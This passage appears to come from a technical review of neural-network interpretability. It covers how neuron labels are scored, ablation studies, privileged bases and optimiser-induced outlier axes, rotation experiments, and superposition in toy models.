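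Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored 0.8 or higher. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better labels than GPT-4. A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find one. Scores rose when Bills and colleagues used more capable models or had GPT-4 revise its labels after considering counterexamples. By 2026 researchers were using AI research agents to write labels, so these scores are now mostly of historical interest.

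The high scores had problems too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and tested each label in two ways. They had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, and put these into sentences to see whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted the label.

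Only 64% of the inputs that fitted a label activated the neuron, and 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron fitted its label. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between GPT-4's score for a label and the label's accuracy on the new test was −0.1, so a higher score did not indicate a better label.

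Huang and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the way Bills and colleagues chose the passages for scoring. Each score used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron activates only on "2000". The five strongest passages all contain "2000" and fit the label. The error shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If 1% of passages do, the chance of finding at least one among five is

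$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

The label could get a perfect score about 95% of the time even though it is wrong for half of the years it names.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, so their test penalised labels that described only a neuron's strong activations. This may explain part of the 50% figure, but it can't explain why more than a third of the inputs that fitted the labels produced no activation at all.

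### Which scores are reliable

By 2025 researchers were testing neuron labels with so many different scores that it was hard to compare their results. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 of these scores into one mathematical framework. Their example uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet".

| Label | Recall: share of activating pictures that fit the label | Precision: share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
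|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall can't distinguish the label "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and precision can't distinguish it from "dog", which is too narrow. People who check only whether a neuron's strongest examples fit the label are measuring recall, so they would accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

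Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. Both start from a neuron's correct label and a list of the inputs that fit it. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list doubles in length, which makes the label too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. The researchers ran the tests on neurons and probes from vision and language models and counted how often each score fell noticeably. To pass, a score had to do so more than 90% of the time, both in these tests and in simulations with ideal neurons.

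| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when the labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
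| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |

Two other scores, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, passed. Another common score, the difference in average activation between inputs that fit the label and inputs that don't, failed the missing-labels test.

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose 1,000 inputs in a million contain a concept and the neuron activates on exactly those. Wrongly marking another 1,000 inputs as containing the concept lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because the other 998,000 inputs that lack the concept are still marked correctly. IoU ignores those 998,000 inputs and falls from 1 to 0.5.

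The method of Bills and colleagues, which mixes the strongest inputs with random ones, failed for the reason Huang and colleagues had given, because a small random sample seldom contains any of the inputs that the label wrongly includes. It also did poorly on neurons whose function is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs averaged 0.88, the best of any score, while the mixed sample averaged 0.66.

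### Labels with several parts

If a neuron responds to several things, any single label will be either too narrow or too vague. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to divide the label into parts. One model takes the passages that activate the neuron most and writes a long description of every plausible pattern. Another breaks the description into simple conditions, and a clustering step groups those with similar meanings. For each group, a model then writes a separate label, tests how well it predicts the neuron's activations, and revises it over about five rounds.

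Liu and colleagues tested the method on selected layers of three language models. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The revisions raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer.

The number of meanings found depends partly on how finely the clustering divides them. One neuron had separate groups for causation and for prepositions, which a linguist might consider related. The method also starts from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, so it can miss a meaning that produces only weak activations. A count of five therefore doesn't measure how many unrelated features share a neuron.

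### Removing a neuron

A unit can track a property that the network never uses. Freiesleben therefore says that a unit represents a concept only if the unit responds to the concept and removing the unit damages the network's ability to use the concept. Ablation tests the second requirement.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective units are also the most important. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

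$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.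 In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might give a misleading picture of how a network works. But they measured selectivity only for classes, and they acknowledged that their results might not apply to features in general. For example, a unit that responds only to wheels has a clear meaning, but it would have low class selectivity because it would be active for cars, buses and bicycles.

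Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks was a version of AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because it is an average over 365 classes, so a 50-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.14 points.

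For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Almost any unit will look important if it is judged by the worst of 365 class results, but Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer, and this did less damage to the worst-affected class. Removing more selective units caused larger losses in particular classes. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for each class could predict which class would lose the most accuracy in 38% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random guess.

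Both studies can be right. Selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for overall accuracy but a fairly good guide to its importance for a few classes. The second result is more relevant to testing a label. If a unit is labelled "beds", removing it should affect accuracy on bedrooms and hostels but not on waterfalls.

### Why redundancy hides a neuron's importance

Removing one neuron at a time can still give the wrong answer if other neurons do the same job. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 when a picture contains a bed and 0 otherwise, and a later neuron computes

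$$y = \min(1,\; h_1 + h_2)$$

When there is a bed, $y$ is 1. Removing either neuron alone leaves $y$ at 1, so each neuron seems useless, but removing both makes $y$ 0 and the network can no longer detect the bed. If the later neuron instead needs both inputs, removing either one eliminates the response, so each neuron seems responsible for all of it. In both cases, the effects of removing each neuron separately don't add up to the effect of removing both.

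*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that different units in a network represented some of the same features, which made the network resistant to damage. Removing neurons in groups can account for this redundancy, but there are far too many groups to try them all. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. This search can still miss a pair of neurons that are exact copies, because removing either one first has no effect.

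These results also complicate one of Freiesleben's objections. He notes that *Network Dissection* labelled as many as 37 units "airplane" in one network, and he expects that removing them all would make the network only slightly worse at recognising airplanes. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that removing so many units could matter a great deal. But they chose units by how much damage removing them caused, not by their labels, so they did not test his prediction directly.

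Dropout, which switches units off at random during training, encourages redundancy. Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet. Removing any one unit then reduced accuracy on particular classes much less, and *Network Dissection* could label fewer units. So how much a single neuron matters depends partly on how the network was trained.

The effect of an ablation also depends on the value at which units are fixed. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero.

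The same difficulty affects a causal test that Huang and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL. For a neuron with a label about years, they could give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value for a different year. If the neuron alone determined which year the model used, the answer should change to match. They found little or no sign of this across the labels they tested. This rules out the idea that the model relies on the labelled neuron alone for the concept, but the neuron may still help represent it, since other neurons may carry the same information.

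### Training a network without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation altogether. An ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so the result can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed what the network was trained to do. To the usual measure of error they added a term for the average class selectivity of its units:

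$$\text{loss} = \text{error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

Training makes the loss as small as possible, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive $\alpha$ encourages them.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. A moderate penalty on selectivity lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and got worse below about 0.10. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity even slightly reduced accuracy, and a strong reward reduced it to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

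The penalty might only have moved class selectivity from single units to directions that combine them. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the directions with the highest class selectivity. In most layers, even these were less selective than their counterparts in the ordinary network, so the penalty had reduced selectivity overall. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective directions were about as selective as in the ordinary network, so the penalty may have done little more there than move selectivity off the single units.

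The experiment shows that an image classifier can work well with few class-selective units, but such units can still matter in a network that has them. The networks with the bed and waterfall units were trained without any penalty, and they relied on those units for particular classes. Leavitt and Morcos tested only convolutional image classifiers. Like Morcos and colleagues before them, they measured selectivity for whole classes, not for the simpler features, such as wheels, that make up a class.

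## Whether the neuron axes differ from other directions

A neuron is one direction among infinitely many in its layer. When Bolukbasi and colleagues labelled coordinates of BERT's vectors, they could label random directions just as well. If that were true of every layer, there would be little reason to study neurons rather than any other set of directions. Whether the neuron axes are special depends on the operations around the layer and, less obviously, on the training method.

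### The rotation argument

Suppose a network's only use for a list of numbers $h$ is to compute weighted sums $Wh$. Let $R$ be a rotation, which turns the whole space around the origin, and let $R^\top$ be the rotation that undoes it. Then

$$Wh = (WR^\top)(Rh)$$

If $R$ is a rotation, replacing the activations $h$ with $Rh$ and the weights $W$ applied to them with $WR^\top$ leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, if $W$ is (3, 1) and $h$ is (2, 1), the output is 7. A quarter turn changes $h$ to (−1, 2) and $W$ to (−1, 3), so the first coordinate of $h$ goes from 2 to −1, but the output is still 7. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary in a purely linear stretch of a network, and there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

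An elementwise nonlinearity changes this. If the totals going into a ReLU layer are (2, −1), the activations are (2, 0), and a quarter turn takes them to (0, 2). But if the quarter turn comes first, the totals become (1, 2), and the ReLU leaves them as they are. The two results differ because

$$\sigma(Rz) \neq R\,\sigma(z)$$

for most rotations. Reordering the neurons is still harmless, as is multiplying a ReLU neuron's total by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant. Most other changes of axes would change what the layer computes.

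The next layer could use a rotated copy of the activations just as well, because its weights could undo the rotation. So the neuron axes are special because of how the network produces the activations, not because of how later layers use them.

In a transformer's MLP block, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the MLP activations have a privileged basis. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ then mixes them and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that every block reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix that could absorb a change of axes. The architecture therefore gives neither the MLP's outputs nor the residual stream a privileged basis. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that far fewer units are needed when they are MLP activations rather than MLP outputs. It may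 also help explain the BERT result, since those coordinates came from the end of a layer rather than inside an MLP block.

### Unusual axes in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found, however, that some coordinates of the residual stream in large trained transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. This should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. A strong feature would then point in a random direction and contribute about $1/\sqrt d$ of its strength to each of the $d$ coordinates, or about one thirty-sixth in a stream of 1,280 dimensions.

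Elhage and colleagues studied the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of that width. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had values above 6 or below −6 somewhere in a large batch of text. To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which indicates how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean of }(x_i-\mu)^4}{\big(\text{mean of }(x_i-\mu)^2\big)^2}$$

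Here $x_i$ are the coordinates of one vector and $\mu$ is their average. If the features point in random directions, the coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A single outlier can raise the kurtosis well above that. For example, if 1,279 of 1,280 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the other is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 in its ordinary coordinates but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values were lined up with the axes.

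Elhage and colleagues then looked for what caused the outliers. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic also depend on the axes, but rotating all of the trained model's matrices barely changed its performance. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every block, and it learned as well as the original. The outliers disappeared from the stream but were still present in the rotated coordinates that the blocks worked in.

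This left the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which is the list of how much each weight affects the error. Its path is the same whichever axes one uses. The popular optimiser Adam instead divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its path depends on the axes even when the network's function does not. For example, a gradient of (3, 0) on the first step produces a step of (1, 0), times the learning rate. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.12, 2.12) and the step becomes (1, 1), which is 41% longer.

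Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause, and later experiments gave much stronger evidence. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, even though gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent in versions of GPT-2. They also modified Adam to keep its running averages in randomly rotated coordinates. This removed the outliers without making the model worse, so its performance does not depend on them.

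The axes may be less unusual in models trained with other optimisers, such as Muon, which developers of several recent large models have used. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Adam scales each entry of a weight matrix separately, while Muon normalises the matrix as a whole. Rotating the axes only rotates Muon's update, so Muon does not favour particular axes as Adam does.

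It is unclear whether the outlier coordinates mean anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input is. But Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features line up with them. In either case, the way a model is trained can make a coordinate unusual even if the coordinate has no recognisable meaning.

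### Random directions and rotated layers

The rotation argument leaves open whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet. They picked out the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then those with the largest projections onto a random direction. Within each set, the images looked alike. One unit in the digit network seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lay in the space as a whole and not in individual units. They relied on looking at the strongest examples, without a score or a blind comparison.

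In 2017, Bau and colleagues used their labelling method, *Network Dissection*, to test whether a layer's neuron axes differ from other directions. If most directions are meaningful, rotating the layer should change which concepts its axes match but not how many, whereas the number should fall if training produces special axes. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, applied a random rotation, and counted the different concepts that matched at least one axis. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

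The rotation did not remove any information. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet on either the original activations or a rotated copy. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and both lost many of their matches. So a layer can remain nearly as useful for classification while its individual axes become much harder to label.

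Szegedy and Bau got seemingly conflicting results because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the examples with the strongest activations. Bau and colleagues scored every position where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% across the whole dataset. Suppose that dogs appear in 500 of 100,000 image patches, and that a neuron and a random direction each mark 500 patches. If the fifteen strongest patches for each all contain dogs, the neuron and the direction look equally meaningful by Szegedy's method. But if 150 of the neuron's patches contain dogs and only 30 of the direction's do, their intersection-over-union scores are 0.18 and 0.03. Bau's threshold is 0.04, so only the neuron gets the label "dog".

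Zhou and colleagues compared the best detectors of five concepts before and after a rotation. The patches that most strongly activated a rotated "head" detector, for example, looked highly consistent, but the detector scored lower over the whole dataset than the original unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation for BERT, that inputs at the far end of any direction tend to be alike, probably applies here too.

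The difference in measures may not explain the whole disagreement. Five concepts are too few to show how often coherent top examples go with a poor overall score, and the two groups did not test the same set of directions. *Network Dissection* would also fail to detect a rotated axis that matched a concept not on its list. Still, its result is stronger evidence about the axes in general because it covers far more of each unit's responses.

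Training also affects how well the axes match concepts. Zhou and colleagues could match considerably fewer concepts to units in a network trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suggest that batch normalisation may make it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns, but their experiment did not test this.

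### Neurons and principal components

Neurons could be much better than a random set of axes and still be worse than a well-chosen one. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activation vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

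Dey and colleagues measured, among other things, the share of a layer's variance that a set of directions explains. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, explaining 80% of the variance took 42 principal components or the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance.

The principal components had to explain at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, because by definition no other set of perpendicular directions of that size explains more. For instance, if two neurons always have the same activation, one component explains all of their variance and each neuron explains half. The size of the gap still shows that the neurons' activations are strongly correlated, so a few dozen combinations of neurons describe most of the variation. But a component that explains a lot of variance may mix several concepts.

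For their second measure, ablation, Dey and colleagues removed directions one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and tracked AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing components lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. This is better evidence that the components matter to the network, though removing a top component also takes away more of the variance than removing a top neuron does. Overall accuracy can also hide a neuron's importance for a few classes, as it did with the bed and waterfall units.

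The user study tested interpretability directly by showing 22 participants two rows of images for each neuron or component, one ordered along the axis and one shuffled, and asking them to pick the row that changed smoothly from left to right. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, especially in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

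The task measures whether people can see an orderly change, which is not quite the same as recognising a concept. People could easily order pictures along a direction that ran from dark to bright, even if brightness had little to do with the network's decisions. Conversely, a neuron that was inactive for everything except dogs might show little change along most of its row. Dey and colleagues also took their values before the nonlinearity, so their "neurons" are the summed inputs to it, not its outputs.

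These results are compatible with Bau's. The neuron axes in AlexNet match far more concepts than randomly rotated axes do, but the top principal components capture more of the layer's variation and are easier for people to put in order. Principal components are not necessarily the best alternative, because they have to be perpendicular even though features may not be. Methods that learn a dictionary of directions drop this restriction.

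### Axes shared between networks and brains

Another way to test whether the neuron axes are special is to check whether networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar neurons. If the axes were arbitrary, two such networks might represent the same information but divide it among their neurons in unrelated ways. Representational similarity analysis can't detect this difference.

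Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, therefore developed a score that depends on the axes. For two layers of equal size, it pairs each neuron in one with a neuron in the other so that the average correlation across pairs is as high as possible. Suppose the neurons in two small layers have these correlations:

| | Network 2, neuron 1 | Network 2, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, neuron 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
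| Network 1, neuron 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The best pairing matches neuron 1 in each layer with neuron 2 in the other, for a score of 0.8. When the layers differ in size, the method splits a neuron's weight across several matches. Every neuron in a layer has the same total weight, so a large layer can't get a high score merely because it has more neurons to choose from.

Khosla and Williams compared image classifiers and gradually rotated one network's axes. The similarity score between the networks fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened whether the networks differed in starting weights, architecture, or training images. Their axes were similar but far from identical. The score does not depend on labels, so it can detect shared axes even when nobody knows what they represent.

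The same score was used to compare networks with fMRI recordings from four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. The usual method, which predicts each voxel from a weighted combination of a network's units, ranked the networks in much the same way for three different visual pathways. The matching score distinguished the pathways, and networks trained to recognise objects matched the ventral pathway, which is important for object recognition, better than the other two. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) later reported consistent axes across different people's brains as well. In fMRI data, though, the axes are voxels, not single cells.

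Shared axes might help a network do its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers whose axes they pushed either towards or away from those of a reference network. The classifiers pushed towards the reference were more accurate, whichever layer the researchers altered, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. But the score used to match axes also depends on the overall arrangement of the activations, so these classifiers may have been more accurate because their activations resembled those of a network that already worked, not because of their axes in particular.

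Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical reason to expect different networks to share neuron axes. Suppose the inputs to the ReLUs in a layer are $(x_1, x_2)$ in one network and the same pair rotated by 45 degrees in another. A linear map converts one network's inputs into the other's exactly. After the ReLU, the first network's outputs bend where $x_1 = 0$ or $x_2 = 0$, while the second's bend along the diagonals. No linear map can move a bend, so the two networks no longer match at the next layer. If two networks match up to a linear map both before and after the nonlinearity, their bends must be in the same places, so their axes must match too.

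The theorem applies only to neurons that the task uses. A neuron is used if inputs fall on both sides of its bend and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Let $m$ be the smallest number of such neurons with which a network of that design can solve the task, and $d$ the number of neurons in the first network's layer. Then at least $m/d$ of that layer's axes match axes in the other network. If a task needs 600 neurons, at least three-quarters of the axes in a layer of 800 must match, but only a tenth are guaranteed to match in a layer of 6,000. Trained networks often have spare and redundant neurons, so the guarantee may be weak in practice. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, since real networks almost never match exactly.

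### Privileged axes without single meanings

Even in a ReLU layer with random weights, the neuron axes differ from other directions. A typical neuron outputs exactly zero on about half of its inputs, whereas the projection of the layer's activations onto a random direction is almost never exactly zero. This difference exists without any training, so it can't show that neurons represent recognisable concepts.

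Bau's rotations indicate that training can give some axes a clear meaning, but not all. In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues studied, people could agree on an interpretation for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer and 57 of the 96 in the first. People judged the units by their strongest examples, so these counts probably overstate how many units have a single meaning. Khosla and Williams, who found shared axes in several kinds of network, also note that most hidden units have no obvious meaning.

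Two networks can share a neuron axis even if the neuron responds to more than one feature. Suppose each network has a neuron with activation $\text{ReLU}(A + B)$, where $A$ is the strength of evidence for a cat and $B$ the strength of evidence for a car. Each neuron would respond to both cats and cars, but the two neurons' activations would have a correlation of 1, and rotating either layer would usually lower the match.

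A privileged basis is therefore a reason to examine neurons before arbitrary directions, but each neuron's label still needs its own test. Randomly rotating a layer provides a useful control. If a method finds as many meaningful axes in the rotated copy as in the original, as happened with BERT, its results are not evidence that the neuron axes differ from other directions.

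## Why one neuron responds to several things

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The neuron, known as 4e:55 after its layer and position, is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that was the main model studied in early interpretability research. 4e:55 became the most famous example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs.

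Olah and colleagues argued that the neuron responds to cats and to cars, not to some subtle property they share. The images they synthesised to activate it contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They saw polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to interpreting a network one neuron at a time. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't consider separately.

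A neuron may respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs because the layer has more features than neurons, because its features lie along directions that don't match the neuron axes, or because features share neurons by accident. The inputs may also be related in a way the researchers missed.

### Superposition in a toy model

Olah and colleagues suggested that networks spread features across many neurons to fit more features into a limited number of neurons. They called this superposition. A layer of $d$ neurons has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$, so a network could give each feature one of these directions. The features would then interfere with each other, because an active feature also produces a small projection onto every direction that overlaps its own.

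To find out when this is worth the price, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

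Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction for feature $i$. The entries of $W^\top W$ are the overlaps $W_i \cdot W_j$ between directions. Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

Without the ReLU, the network represents the $m$ most important features along perpendicular directions and leaves out the rest, because the interference from an extra feature always increases the loss by more than representing that feature reduces it. With the ReLU, the network still represents only $m$ features when they are active most of the time, but it starts to represent more as they become sparser.

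The simplest case is two features in one dimension. With $W = (1, -1)$, the single hidden number is $x_1 - x_2$. It is positive when only feature 1 is active and negative when only feature 2 is, so the ReLU can restore either one exactly. But if both are active at the same strength, the hidden number is 0 and both are lost.

Sparsity determines how often features are active together. With five features, each active 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and 2% have two or more. If each feature were instead active half of the time, 81% of inputs would have two or more.

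### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. The features' directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.31$. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 144° = -0.81$.

Suppose that every direction has length 1 and that only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The projections onto the five directions are

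$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

The ReLU removes the negative values but leaves false readings of 0.31 for features 2 and 5. A bias of −0.31 lowers these to zero as well, leaving only feature 1, at 0.69.

The same weights and bias give mixed results when two features are active at strength 1:

| Output for | Only 1 active | 1 and 2 active | 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0 |
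| Feature 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are present together, the output is correct, because the overlap raises each of them by exactly as much as the bias lowers it. When features 1 and 3 are present together, each reduces the other's projection to 0.19, and the bias removes what is left. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so part of that total remains after the bias is applied. The output therefore contains feature 2, which is absent from the input, and omits features 1 and 3. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way.

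Even a single active feature loses some detail. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate for the bias by using longer directions. With directions of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a feature of strength 1 comes out at about 1, but one of strength 0.5 comes out at about 0.28, and one below 0.31 disappears. Superposition is therefore better suited to features that are either present or absent than to finely graded ones.

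Training can reduce the damage by determining which features overlap. In the toy networks, features that often occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room. If there wasn't, they got nearby directions or merged into a single direction that represented their average. Features that never occurred together were the most likely to overlap.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves bounds on how many dimensions this kind of storage needs. Suppose a layer represents $m$ features, at most $k$ of which are active at once, and a weighted sum must be able to read each feature. A number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and nearly that many are necessary. By this formula, squaring the number of features doubles the required dimensions, while doubling the number active at once quadruples them.

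### From hidden dimensions to neurons

No nonlinearity acts on the two hidden numbers in the pentagon network, and rotating them would change nothing, so they are not neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer. In networks with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several features, and some networks had both single-feature and multi-feature neurons.

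The hidden ReLU was not useful in this task, which Elhage and colleagues recognised as a significant weakness. They then trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. These networks could compute on features in superposition as well as store them. But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their findings would apply to real networks.

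Gurnee and colleagues found the closest match in real language models when they studied seven models from the Pythia family. Many neurons in the early layers activated on large sets of unrelated phrases, and several such neurons together could pick out a particular phrase, such as "social security". In roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers, the weights and biases also resembled those of toy networks in superposition. Some neurons in the middle layers, by contrast, seemed dedicated to a single property, such as whether the text was Python code.

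### Shared neurons without superposition

Finding a combination of neurons that isolates a feature does not establish superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* stresses that a layer can have polysemantic neurons even if it represents fewer features than it has neurons. The features may be perpendicular to one another but rotated away from the neuron axes, as in the earlier two-neuron example.

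Chance can also lead one neuron to respond to several features. Suppose that 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, depending on the network's starting weights. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so about five pairs will share one even though nine-tenths of the neurons are free. Training will separate a pair only if sharing a neuron raises the error. Sharing may not raise the error if later layers can use other neurons to tell the two features apart.

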